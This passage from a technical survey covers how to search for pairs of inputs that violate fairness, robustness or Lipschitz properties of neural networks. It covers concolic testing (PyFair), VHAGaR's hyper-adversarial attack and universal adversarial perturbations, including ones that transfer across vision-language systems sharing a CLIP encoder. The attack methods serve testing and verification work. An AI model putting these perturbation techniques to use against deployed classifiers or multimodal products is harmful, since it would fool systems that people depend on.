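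The definition of coverage has to change as well. Suppose the credit model computes its score s with two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), and returns a − b. Neuron a is active for approved applicants and b for refused ones. The table shows three pairs:

| u | Active neuron with p = 0 | Active neuron with p = 1 | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | b | Both refused |
| 8 | a | a | Both approved |
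| 4.8 | b | a | Different |

After the first two pairs, neuron coverage is 100%, even if the tester counts the neurons of each run separately. Neither measure can increase further, so neither can guide a fuzzer to the third pair. That pair violates the property, but only its combination of the two activation patterns is new.

Counting whole combinations works only for tiny networks. A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns, so a pair of inputs has up to 4ᴺ combinations, and in a large network nearly every pair would count as new. A measure that scales better records, for each neuron, whether some pair has activated it only in the first run and whether some pair has activated it only in the second. This gives 2N goals, and in the table only the violating pair meets any of them. The measure is still a heuristic, because two inputs can get different decisions even when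 they activate the same neurons. One could also join the activation vectors of both runs and apply TensorFuzz's distance rule, but most new vectors would then come from new applicants rather than from a growing difference between the two runs.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) defines a coverage criterion for pairs of inputs. A pair "SS-covers" two neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons switch between active and inactive from one input to the other, while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its state. This is stricter than neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be active for one of the two inputs. The criterion is meant to show how one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer, so the two inputs can be any pair. To use it for a relational property, the tester would have to restrict it to pairs that satisfy the input condition.

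*HyDiff* combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. It tracks several signals at once, including differences in output, differences in the branches that the two executions take, and ordinary branch coverage (Noller, 2020). Neural-network robustness is one of HyDiff's three test cases.

### Does neuron coverage track the finding of faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest direct test of whether DeepXplore's coverage measure correlates with the share of test images that fool a network. They modified two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over the neurons of a layer. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, then measured the correlation.

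Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), and 33 were negative. Average attack success was 65% without the extra term, 53% at its lowest weight and 35% at its highest. The images also tended to look less natural. In one suite with equal numbers of all ten digits, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to label 45% of the images as 8. The digit 8 normally activates the most neurons.

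Part of the fall in attack success is unsurprising, since any second objective takes effort away from the first. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites generated by DeepXplore and found no strong positive correlation there either. They also explain why high coverage may be a poor goal. If one neuron detects cars and another detects stop signs, a single image with both covers the two neurons, and the tester never sees a road with only one of them. They warn against maximising coverage but do not call the measure useless.

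Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared 25 metrics on 100 networks and found what its title states. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also tested newer criteria. One of these scores how surprising an input's activations are compared with the training data. On two of the networks, it correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space these criteria divide up, so a search designed to find them will succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

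One reply from defenders of coverage is that the older criteria measure the wrong thing. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes NLC, which drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. In its experiments, NLC correlated with both a test suite's diversity and its ability to reveal faults.

The other reply is that coverage-driven search finds different defects from gradient search. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven search finds fewer defects. However, retraining a network against gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven search had found. This is a reason to run both, though the difference may come from the random mutations rather than the coverage measure.

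*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for NLC by showing that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the result is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

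Kim and colleagues also object to using faults to evaluate coverage. A suite of only edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary inputs untested. This objection applies to the critics' experiments as much as to NLC's. A weak correlation between coverage and attack success makes coverage a poor guide for falsification, where the only aim is to find a violation, but it doesn't refute coverage as a measure of how much ordinary behaviour a suite exercises.

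All of these experiments count faults on single inputs, so it is still unknown how well a coverage measure for pairs would work. Until someone tests one, the sensible choice is to guide the search by the violation margin and use coverage only to choose among pairs with similar margins. Coverage has also worked better as a rule for building a corpus, as in TensorFuzz, than as a term in the objective.

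### Concolic search

Concolic (concrete and symbolic) search negates conditions as symbolic generation does, but takes them from the network itself instead of from a decision tree. It runs the network on a concrete input and records the conditions that determined its path. In a ReLU network, each neuron contributes one condition, which is whether its input is positive. The solver then looks for an input that violates one of these conditions but satisfies those before it, and the search repeats with that input. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes the same procedure in SAGE, a tool that applies it to ordinary software on an industrial scale.

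In the two-copy credit model, a run with u = 2 refuses both applicants. The recorded conditions are u ≤ 5 for p = 0 and u ≤ 4.5 for p = 1. Negating the second gives

u ≤ 5 and u > 4.5,

and any solution is a violation. The solver finds one just as easily if the interval is a thousand times narrower, which is the main advantage over random draws and gradient steps. The drawback is the number of paths. A network with 50 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ activation patterns, about 10¹⁵, and its two-copy version has up to 2¹⁰⁰. Many of them are impossible, but the search may need a solver call to rule each one out.

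PyFair applies concolic search to the two-copy network. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a protected feature x, an unprotected feature y and three hidden neurons. PyFair starts from (x, y, x′) = (0, 5, 0). The first hidden neuron computes x − y = −5, so PyFair first records the condition x − y ≤ 0. It then records conditions for the other neurons in both copies and puts the negated conditions in a queue.

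The first query returns (1, 0, 2), for which the two decisions agree. The next four rounds also find no violation. In the seventh iteration, counting the initial run, the solver returns (1, 2, 0), and the network gives different decisions for (1, 2) and (0, 2). PyFair never measures how close a pair is to a violation. It takes the queries in order, so the query that reveals a violation may be at the end of a long queue.

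If the queue empties without a violation, every path has been ruled out or has led to equal decisions. This proves fairness if the solver's formulas describe the network and its valid inputs exactly.

### What PyFair found

Huang and colleagues' main comparison covers 25 networks and uses PyCT, the concolic tester on which PyFair builds, without the two-copy network. PyCT keeps a person's unprotected features fixed and lets the solver change only the protected one. It had up to 1,500 people as seeds for each network. The comparison was with Fairify, a verifier that also uses a constraint solver:

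| Dataset | Protected attribute | Networks | PyCT found a violating pair | Fairify found a violating pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | Race | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| German credit | Sex | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 25 | 23 | 19 |

The two tools had different time limits. Fairify stopped after 1,800 seconds, while three of PyCT's successes took longer, including one that took 36,028 seconds (ten hours). Without those three, PyCT would have 20 successes to Fairify's 19. In the ten-hour search, only 20 of PyCT's 147,185 solver queries produced a new input.

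Random sampling can miss violations, as it did for the bank networks BM1 to BM4. To estimate bias, Huang and colleagues drew 100 people from the data, gave each a random new age, counted the changed decisions and repeated this for 100 rounds. The estimate was 0% for all four networks, but PyCT found a violating pair in each. For BM2, it needed only 13 test inputs and 33 seconds. Each round of sampling tested one random age per person, whereas the solver could look for any age that changes the network's path.

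The result was the reverse on the German credit network GC4. PyCT tried all 1,500 seeds and made 15,000 solver queries over 52,218 seconds (more than 14 hours), but none returned a solution. Fairify did find a violating pair, so the network was unfair. If sex has two values in the data, a tester could have covered every pair that PyCT could have found, almost instantly, by running the network on each of the 1,500 people with the other value. A solver is worth using when it can also change the unprotected features, which requires the two-copy network.

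That version, PyFair proper, found violating pairs in 15 of 17 networks. Each search started from a single input and allowed several protected attributes to change together, which makes violations easier to find than in the PyCT test. Both failures were again on German credit networks. On GC4, PyFair stopped after 1,841 seconds and 2,091 solver answers, and on GC5 it ran out of time. Its running times ranged from 10 seconds to more than 11 hours.

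To test whether PyFair can also prove fairness, Huang and colleagues took the five German credit networks and set to zero all weights from the protected input, age, so that age could not affect the decision. Within 1,800 seconds, PyFair verified two of the five, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. These two started with 22 and 20 queries in the queue, while the three unsolved networks started with 102 to 248. Inspecting the weights would be enough to prove all five networks fair, so the result mostly shows how quickly the number of paths becomes unmanageable.

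Concolic search is therefore most useful on small networks and for violations too narrow for other methods to hit. It can also be combined with other methods. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* describes Driller, which fuzzes a program and calls a solver only when the fuzzer stops making progress. Similarly, a tester could run a margin search first and pass its best pair to the solver when the gradient vanishes or the steps keep overshooting the boundary.

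## Searching for violations of global robustness and for perturbations that fool many inputs

In a search for violations of global robustness, the two inputs can differ slightly in every feature, whereas the inputs of a fairness pair differ only in a few protected features. The tester first has to decide which change in the output counts as a violation.

### Output differences, labels and confidence

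As defined in the earlier table, (ε, δ)-global robustness requires that one output differ by at most δ between any two inputs whose coordinates each differ by at most ε. SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, tries to prove this property. It suits networks that return a quantity, such as a steering angle. For a classifier, it doesn't determine whether the class changes, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) object in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. In the credit model with p = 0, the score is u − 5, so it changes by the same amount as u. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the property holds, yet the model approves u = 5.1 and refuses u = 4.9. With the same ε and δ = 0.1, the pair u = 9 and u = 9.2 violates the property, although the model approves both.

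Requiring the same label for every pair of close inputs doesn't work either. As explained earlier, some pair always straddles a decision boundary, and repeatedly halving the segment between two images with different labels finds one. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, ten halvings leave two differently labelled images whose corresponding pixels differ by less than 0.001. This works equally well on an excellent classifier and a terrible one, so finding such a pair doesn't help to tell them apart.

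Adding a confidence threshold fixes the definition. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class, which should be low near a decision boundary. Athavale and colleagues require the two inputs to get the same class only if the confidence is above a threshold τ for at least one of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, which presents the verifier TwoSafe, calls this the asymmetric property and adds a symmetric one, which requires the same class only if the confidence is above τ for both inputs.

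The paper illustrates the difference with a network that labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. If the threshold is 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. A numerical example from the same paper fits the credit model once a sigmoid turns the model's scores into probabilities. With p = 0, ε = 1.5 and τ = 75%, the model approves u = 6.1 (score 1.1, just over 75% confidence) and refuses u = 4.6 (score −0.4, 60% confidence).

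| Definition | Verdict on this pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output differs by at most δ = 2 | No violation | The scores differ by 1.5 |
| Same label for all close pairs | Violation | One approval, one refusal |
| Asymmetric confidence threshold | Violation | Confidence in the approval is above 75% |
| Symmetric confidence threshold | No violation | Confidence in the refusal is only 60% |

No other pair violates the symmetric property here either. Confidence above 75% requires a score above ln 3 ≈ 1.10 or below −1.10, so a confident approval and a confident refusal lie at least 2.20 apart, which is more than ε.

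The symmetric property suits a bank that sends low-confidence cases to staff. If the system acts on every prediction, a wrong answer does the same damage at 60% confidence as at 95%, so the asymmetric property is the better choice. The tester doesn't have to fix τ before searching. Two close inputs with different labels violate the asymmetric property for every τ below the higher of their confidences, and the symmetric property for every τ below the lower one. For the dog and cat, these limits are 95% and 60%. If the program records both confidences, others can apply their own thresholds later.

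Some papers use "global robustness" to mean something else. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define it as an average over a test set, so no single pair of inputs can violate it. For each test image, they take the largest number of pixels that can be changed without changing the label, and then average these numbers. Two images that tolerate 1 and 99 changed pixels have the same average as two that each tolerate 50.

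### Searching without a fixed input

An ordinary adversarial attack starts from a real photograph x with a known label and searches only for the change d. A search for violations of global robustness varies both x and d, which doubles the number of variables.

The lack of a fixed input causes more trouble than the extra variables. Most points in the space of all images look like noise, and nothing keeps the search near real photographs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that counterexamples from the whole input space may not be meaningful. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this, because restricting the property to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. A proof over the whole space still covers the meaningful images, but a search may return two noise images with different labels.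 Such a pair refutes the property as written, though a developer may reasonably ignore it.

An invented image also has no true label. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge the network's label for a changed input: compare it with that input's true label, the original's true label, or the network's label for the original. Only the last is possible when the search has invented the original. The pair then shows that the network gives two nearly identical images different labels, but not which label is wrong.

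Li and colleagues use a probabilistic program to generate the inputs to search around. The program draws random values step by step and assembles them into an example of a chosen class. Experts can build domain knowledge into it, and its parameters are fitted to training data. The search draws x from the program and looks for violations nearby, so it doesn't test anything the program never produces.

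Violations near a given x may be too rare for random changes to hit. Li and colleagues therefore use adaptive multi-level splitting, which needs only the network's outputs. It applies the violation margin, here the best score of any other class minus the score of the reference class:

1. Draw M random changes to x and compute their margins.
2. Keep the changes with the highest margins, and set a level that only these exceed.
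3. Produce M new changes from the survivors by small random moves that stay above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0, where violations begin.

If each round keeps the best tenth of the changes, finding a violation with a probability of one in ten million takes about seven rounds. With M = 1,000, that is about 7,000 changes plus the intermediate moves, whereas plain random sampling would need ten million changes on average. Repeating these rounds around every x still takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues use them to calibrate a faster estimate, which treats the margins around x as normally distributed.

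### VHAGaR's hyper-adversarial attack

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, computes the lowest confidence threshold at which the network is robust, so the user doesn't have to supply one. It measures confidence in a class as the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. The user chooses a class and a kind of perturbation, such as brightening, shifting or rotating the image, blackening a square, or changing every pixel by up to ε. VHAGaR searches for the input with the highest confidence in that class that a permitted perturbation can cause the network to misclassify. No permitted perturbation can cause the network to misclassify an input with higher confidence.

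Any misclassified example gives a lower bound on this largest lead. Suppose that a perturbation can shift u by up to 1.5 in the credit model. The applicant with u = 6.1 has a lead of 1.1, and a shift to 4.6 turns the approval into a refusal, so the largest lead is at least 1.1. The largest lead is 1.5, reached at u = 6.5, where a shift of −1.5 brings the score to exactly 0, which the model refuses.

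With more than two classes, the lead alone does not determine the confidence. A lead of ln 3 means 75% confidence with two classes, but only 43% with five classes if the other four tie. A tester who states the threshold as a probability should recompute the probability for every pair found.

VHAGaR hands the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with some on-off variables. There is one such variable for each ReLU neuron in each of the two copies of the network. The solver raises a lower bound and reduces an upper bound until they meet or time runs out. To give it a good first lower bound, VHAGaR runs what Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call a hyper-adversarial attack. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation that fools the network on a given input. This one looks for inputs on which such a perturbation exists, starting from thousands of inputs at once:

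1. Take a set of images, add an equal number of random ones, and sort those in class c by their lead.
2. Choose M starting inputs at even steps through the sorted list, so that they cover the whole range of leads. The experiments use M = 10,000.
3. Let both the inputs x₁, …, x_M and their perturbations vary, and use projected gradient steps to maximise the objective below.
4. Keep each xᵢ that is still in class c and whose perturbed version x′ᵢ is in the target class t. The largest lead among them is the lower bound, or 0 if there are none.

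Writing C(x, c) for the lead of class c at x, the objective is

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, c) + Σᵢ λᵢ · min(C(x′ᵢ, t), τ),

where τ is now a small positive number. The first sum rewards inputs with a larger lead, and the second rewards perturbed versions that move towards class t. These aims conflict, because an input with a large lead is hard to misclassify. The factor λᵢ rescales the second gradient to be slightly stronger than the first, by a ratio of 1.01, so misclassification takes priority until it succeeds. Once x′ᵢ leads by τ in class t, the minimum stops rewarding further progress and only the first sum still has an effect.

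In the credit model with a shift of −1.5, an applicant who starts at u = 9 is still approved after the shift, at u = 7.5, so the second term dominates and lowers u. An applicant who starts at u = 5.5 is clearly refused after the shift, at u = 4, so the first term raises u. Both applicants end up near u = 6.5, which is the best example.

The wide range of starting leads helps because nobody knows the best lead in advance, and some starting inputs are likely to be close to it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen show this on a network with 16 inputs, where the perturbation blackens one pixel. Six inputs start with leads of 1 to 6 and all converge to 2, the true maximum, and those that start nearest to 2 reach it first.

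The solver can then discard every combination of neuron states that only allows leads below the bound. VHAGaR also gives the solver hints about which neuron states to try first. It runs the successful inputs and their perturbed versions through the network and records which neurons are active. If a neuron is active for more than 95% of them, the solver first tries "on" for its variable, and if it is inactive for more than 95%, the solver first tries "off". The remaining neurons get no hint. VHAGaR computes the hints separately for the two copies of the network. A bad hint can slow the search, but the solver can still try the other value.

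With the attack, VHAGaR was 1.7 times as fast as without it. Its first lower bound was 1.2 times as high and arrived 6.7 times sooner. After three hours, the final bounds were the same with or without the attack. Most of VHAGaR's 78.6-fold speedup over the bare solver comes from constraints that link corresponding neurons in the two copies.

### What sampling missed

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with two samplers that each examined 70,000 inputs. Dataset sampling estimates, for each real image, the largest lead at which a perturbation succeeds, and returns the highest value. Random sampling does the same for images drawn from a Gaussian distribution but returns the average. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times those of dataset sampling and 25.6 times those of random sampling.

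The table gives four results for small MNIST networks, as percentages of the largest lead that any input can reach. The last column shows the largest lead among the images in the dataset.

| Network and perturbation | VHAGaR | Dataset sampling | Random sampling | Largest lead in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, brightening by up to 0.1 | 22% | 6% | 3% | 73% |
| 550 neurons, black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | 9% | 1.7% | 30% |
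| 550 neurons, black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 2,077 neurons, shift by 1 to 3 pixels | 99% | 25% | 1% | 42% |

In the first row, VHAGaR found an input with a lead of 22% whose label changes when the image gets slightly brighter. A developer who relied on dataset sampling might trust every prediction with a lead above 6%, including this one. Many real digits have leads in this range, so the samplers missed inputs with realistic levels of confidence.

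The other rows are harder to interpret. MNIST digits are white on a black background, so blackening a corner changes little or nothing in a real image, and dataset sampling found no violation. VHAGaR can use images with bright corners. In the last row, the vulnerable input has more than twice the lead of any image in the dataset, so testing the dataset could not have revealed it. How serious these omissions are depends on the images the network will receive in use.

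The factor of 25.6 also exaggerates the weakness of random sampling. An average over 70,000 images will be lower than the worst case among them, and the sampler's confidence interval is only for this average. The samplers were also 115.9 times faster on average, but VHAGaR's extra time doesn't explain the whole difference. In the brightening example, VHAGaR had its first bound, 15%, after about 12 seconds, while dataset sampling took about 24 seconds to reach 6%.

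VHAGaR runs a separate search for each target class, and the results can differ widely. When a black 5 × 5 square covers part of a handwritten 5, the 550-neuron network can mistake it for a 0 at leads of up to 13, but for a 4 only at leads of up to 2. A tester who accepts any wrong class from the attack learns only the larger number.

### Lower bounds on a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest K for which the outputs of any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. Every pair gives a lower bound on K, namely the ratio

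|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖.

A pair of inputs disproves a claimed Lipschitz constant if the distance between their outputs, divided by the distance between the inputs, exceeds that constant. A gradient search can increase this ratio by moving both inputs, as long as it keeps them a minimum distance apart so that rounding errors don't dominate the result.

Although the ratio is largest for inputs very close together, moving a single input towards the point where the network's slope is steepest fails for ReLU networks, because they consist of linear pieces. Suppose the slope is 3 between u = 6 and u = 6.5, and 1 everywhere else. At u = 5, small changes leave the slope at 1, so the search has no direction in which to move. The pair (5, 7) has a ratio of 1.5, because the segment between the two inputs includes the steep piece. Moving the lower input to 6 raises the ratio to 2, and moving the upper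 one to 6.5 raises it to 3, the true constant.

A simple upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares this bound with lower bounds computed from a finite sample. For a ReLU network, the bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This product can be far too high. In the earlier version of the credit model with two hidden neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), both weight matrices have a norm of √2 with respect to u, so the bound is 2, but the output is s, whose slope is 1. If a search finds a lower bound of 1, the two bounds together show only that the constant is at least 1 and at most 2.

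A pair of inputs with a large ratio doesn't necessarily violate (ε, δ)-robustness. Two inputs 0.01 apart whose outputs differ by 0.03 have a ratio of 3, but they don't violate the property if δ = 1. However, if K is a proven upper bound on the ratio, measured with the distance that the property uses, then inputs within ε of each other have outputs that differ by at most Kε, so the property holds whenever Kε ≤ δ.

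### One perturbation for many inputs

A sticker on a camera lens changes every image in the same way. To test whether a change like this can fool a network, we search for a single perturbation d that fools the network on all k given inputs. Researchers call this shared perturbation, listed in the earlier table, a universal perturbation.

The usual objective is an average over the inputs. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies it to networks that recover a message from a noisy signal. If g(xᵢ, d) measures how badly the network does on input i after the change, each step computes

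d ← Π(d + η · (1/k) Σᵢ ∇g(xᵢ, d)),

where η is the step size and Π returns d to its permitted size.

The average can favour a perturbation that fools fewer inputs. Suppose that g is the violation margin and one perturbation d gives three inputs margins of 5, 5 and −1. The average is 3, but the third input keeps its label. Another d that gives all three inputs a margin of 0.1 changes every label, but its average is only 0.1. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) reports this mismatch in an experiment that searches for one change to a few pixels that fools a network on ten images of the same class from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. A better objective value usually came with more misclassified images, but not always.

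Capping each margin at a small positive value, as VHAGaR does, solves the problem. With a cap of 0.1, the first perturbation scores about −0.27 and the second 0.1. If all k labels must change, the search can instead maximise the smallest margin, as in the earlier table of margins.

The gradients for different inputs can also cancel. For the credit applicants with u = 6 and u = 4, a shift of d gives the margins −1 − d and −1 + d. Their average is −1 for every d, so its gradient is zero. As shown earlier, no shift can flip both decisions, but for a real network a zero gradient wouldn't prove that no such shift exists.

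The first algorithm, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), has no average at all. It builds up d one image at a time:

1. Start with d = 0 and take the first image.
2. If d already changes the image's label, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across the decision boundary, and add it to d.
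4. If d is now too large, replace it with the nearest change of permitted size.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until d fools the desired share of them.

Skipping images on which d already fools the network has much the same effect as the cap. The repeated passes are necessary because updating d for one image can stop it from fooling the network on another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. No pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, so people could hardly see the difference. On three networks from 2014 and 2015, the perturbations changed the labels of 93.7% (VGG-F), 84.0% (ResNet-152) and 78.9% (GoogLeNet) of the test images. The rates were at most two percentage points higher on the photographs used for the search. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer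 than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images.

A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of the images. Shuffling the training images produced quite different perturbations for the same network, so a developer who defends against one still faces others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images altered by ten such perturbations, but a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of the images.

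These percentages count changed labels rather than errors, so a photograph counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects the network's wrong label. Anyone can confirm a violating tuple by running the network on its k images with and without d, but a claim about the percentage of all natural images that d fools needs a fresh sample that the search has not used.

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) applies the image-by-image loop to a system that detects network intrusions. This version replaces the search for the smallest extra change with a single gradient step, and uses a mask to limit d to the features that an attacker can modify. The loop runs for a fixed number of passes and returns the last d. Each step is as large as the maximum permitted perturbation, so a step for one input can undo the progress made on many others.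 An implementation should therefore store the best d found so far.

When there are many inputs, averaging their gradients at every step takes a lot of computation. The paper on channel decoders therefore also gives a non-iterative method that computes one gradient per input, smoothed by random noise, and derives a direction d from the matrix of the gradients' second moments. Flipping the sign of a gradient doesn't change its second moments, so a tester should try both d and −d.

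A genetic search can evolve d directly, without access to gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) does this on ImageNet, measuring each candidate on a batch of 64 images and loading a new batch every four generations. Over 64 generations, the search uses about a thousand images, roughly one per class. The same d can score differently on different batches, which makes progress hard to judge. The paper suggests finding a good perturbation on one batch first and adding others later. It also describes the method as computationally intensive for large sets of high-resolution images.

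*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the search to universal perturbations against CLIP, a family of models that many vision-language systems share for processing images. Its experiments include OpenFlamingo-3B and LLaVA-7B, which pair different language models with the same CLIP image encoder. A perturbation that distorts this encoder's output therefore affects both systems, so a tester who finds one should try it on every product that contains the encoder.

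## Checking, counting and using the pairs that are found

A search program usually stores its finds as scaled numbers and category codes, and it may have judged them with an approximation of the network. Before reporting a pair as a violation, the tester should work through four checks:

1. Run the deployed network on both inputs, with the precision and decision rule that it has in use.
2. Convert both inputs back to ordinary records and check the input condition on those records. If the conversion changes a value, repeat the first check.
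3. Make sure that every value is valid and that the values can occur together.
4. Merge pairs that are nearly the same.

### From a find to a confirmed violation

Suppose a solver that works with exact numbers returns u = 4.50000001 in the credit model. With p = 1 the score is 0.00000001, so the model approves the applicant, and with p = 0 it refuses. A deployed model that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds u to 4.5, computes a score of exactly 0 and refuses both applicants.

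Whether a pair counts as a violation depends on the decision rule as well as the precision. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, which treats two outputs as different when the predicted probabilities differ by more than 0.05. If loans are approved above a probability of 0.5, this rule counts 0.80 and 0.90 as a fairness violation although both applicants get the loan, but not 0.49 and 0.51, where only one does.

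Published results for two bank networks, BM4 and BM7, conflict. HyFair certified both as fair, while PyCT and the verifier Fairify reported violating pairs in both. Different definitions of fairness or a bug in one of the tools could explain this. Running the networks on the reported pairs would help to decide. If a network's probabilities for any valid pair differ by more than 0.05, HyFair's certificate for that network is wrong.

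For the second check, the tester should compare the decoded records field by field. If one input has 0.51 for teacher and 0.49 for nurse, and the other has the reverse, the numbers the search program compares are almost identical, but the inputs decode to different jobs.

The third check needs rules that connect features. ADF's clipping only keeps each feature within its own range, so it allows a record of a woman whose relationship is "husband". The tester should also build these rules into the search, so that the search doesn't waste effort on impossible records.

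For the fourth check, Zhang and colleagues remove only exact duplicates. A stricter rule merges any two finds that differ by one unit in one feature, so a chain of such neighbours counts as one find, however long it is.

### What a raw count measures

For gender on Census Income, ADF's global phase found 334 discriminatory inputs, and the local phase brought the total to 47,644, or about 143 per seed. When Zhang and colleagues stopped ADF after 500 seconds, it had found 4,164. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran ADF for an hour on a network of their own and counted 11,540. The elevenfold difference between 47,644 and 4,164 is due to the budget alone.

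Running a search to the end would not solve this, because there are usually too many possible inputs for it to finish. The datasets that Du and Chen use allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different inputs. If only 1% of the largest input space were discriminatory, there would be about 41 trillion inputs to list.

The unit of counting can also change the result. Suppose the network approves 45 of the 90 variants of one person in Census Income and refuses the other 45. A tester can report this as one person, 90 discriminatory inputs or 45 × 45 = 2,025 violating pairs.

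### Better measures

**Share of a stated distribution.** The tester draws records from a stated source and reports the fraction that are discriminatory. The result has to include the source because the fraction depends on it. Testing one network on Census Income, Xiao and colleagues found that 7.1% of randomly generated records and 16.3% of the dataset's records were discriminatory for race. For age, the shares were 10.7% and 26.9%.

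The share also depends on how many counterparts the test covers for each person. If a person's decision changes for only one of eight other age groups, a test of all eight will find the change, but a test of one random age group will miss it seven times out of eight. The precision of the share depends on the sample size. A measured share of 7% from 1,000 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.4% to 8.6%.

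**Size of the violation.** The violation margin ranks pairs by how clearly the two decisions differ. HyFair instead counts the distinct outcomes for each person, as DICE does. On one Census Income network, HyFair found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, of which only about four had the maximum of 19 distinct outcomes.

**Number of separate regions.** Akash and colleagues observe that Z3, the solver Fairify uses, tends to return pairs from one small region, while HyFair's solver returns pairs from many. A hundred pairs from one region may reveal less about the network than ten pairs from different regions.

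*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a tool that uses a decision tree to find regions of mostly unfair pairs. Remi labels each tested pair as fair or unfair, then fits the tree to predict the label from the features. Each leaf that contains mostly unfair pairs becomes a rule. In a small hiring program, 2,250 of 30,000 applicants got a different decision when their ethnicity was changed. Remi produced 97 rules, which covered 98% of these applicants.

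Even so, the number of rules greatly exaggerates the number of faults. The program hires applicants whose college rank r is at most 5 or whose years of experience y exceed r − 5. Belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to r. If r is the rank before this addition, the decision changes in exactly two cases:

- 0 < r ≤ 5 and y ≤ r
- r > 5 and r − 5 < y ≤ r

Together these form one connected region with slanted edges. Each split in the tree tests a single feature, so the tree needs dozens of rectangles to cover the region.

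For each of 12 Census Income neural networks, Remi produced more than 400 rules, which covered between 41% and 84% of the finds. But on one network, a single rule with only two conditions covered 58% of the finds.

**Time to first find.** The time taken to find the first pair is the natural measure for a tester who only wants to refute the property, but it is misleading without the number of failed runs. On a network called AC4, Fairify took 71 seconds on average to find its first pair, with a standard deviation of zero. It found only 0.4 pairs per run on average, so the 71 seconds probably come from a single successful run.

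### Pairs that describe nobody

Changing only a married man's gender produces an input that describes a female husband. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) notes that such tests can be unrealistic and lead to false positives. Remi therefore also changes "husband" to "wife".

This changes the property being tested. The survey *Fairness Testing* uses the term "causal fairness" for the version that changes only the protected attribute. In counterfactual fairness, the features that the protected attribute influences change with it. The hiring program's decision function never uses ethnicity, so it satisfies causal fairness, yet it violates counterfactual fairness for 2,250 applicants. However, to test counterfactual fairness, the tester has to know which features depend on the protected attribute, and two testers may disagree about that.

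Even when both people in a pair could exist, they may be very unlike anyone in the data. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. They argue that such pairs give a false picture of how fair a model is in practice, and built LIMI to find more natural ones.

### How LIMI searches for natural pairs

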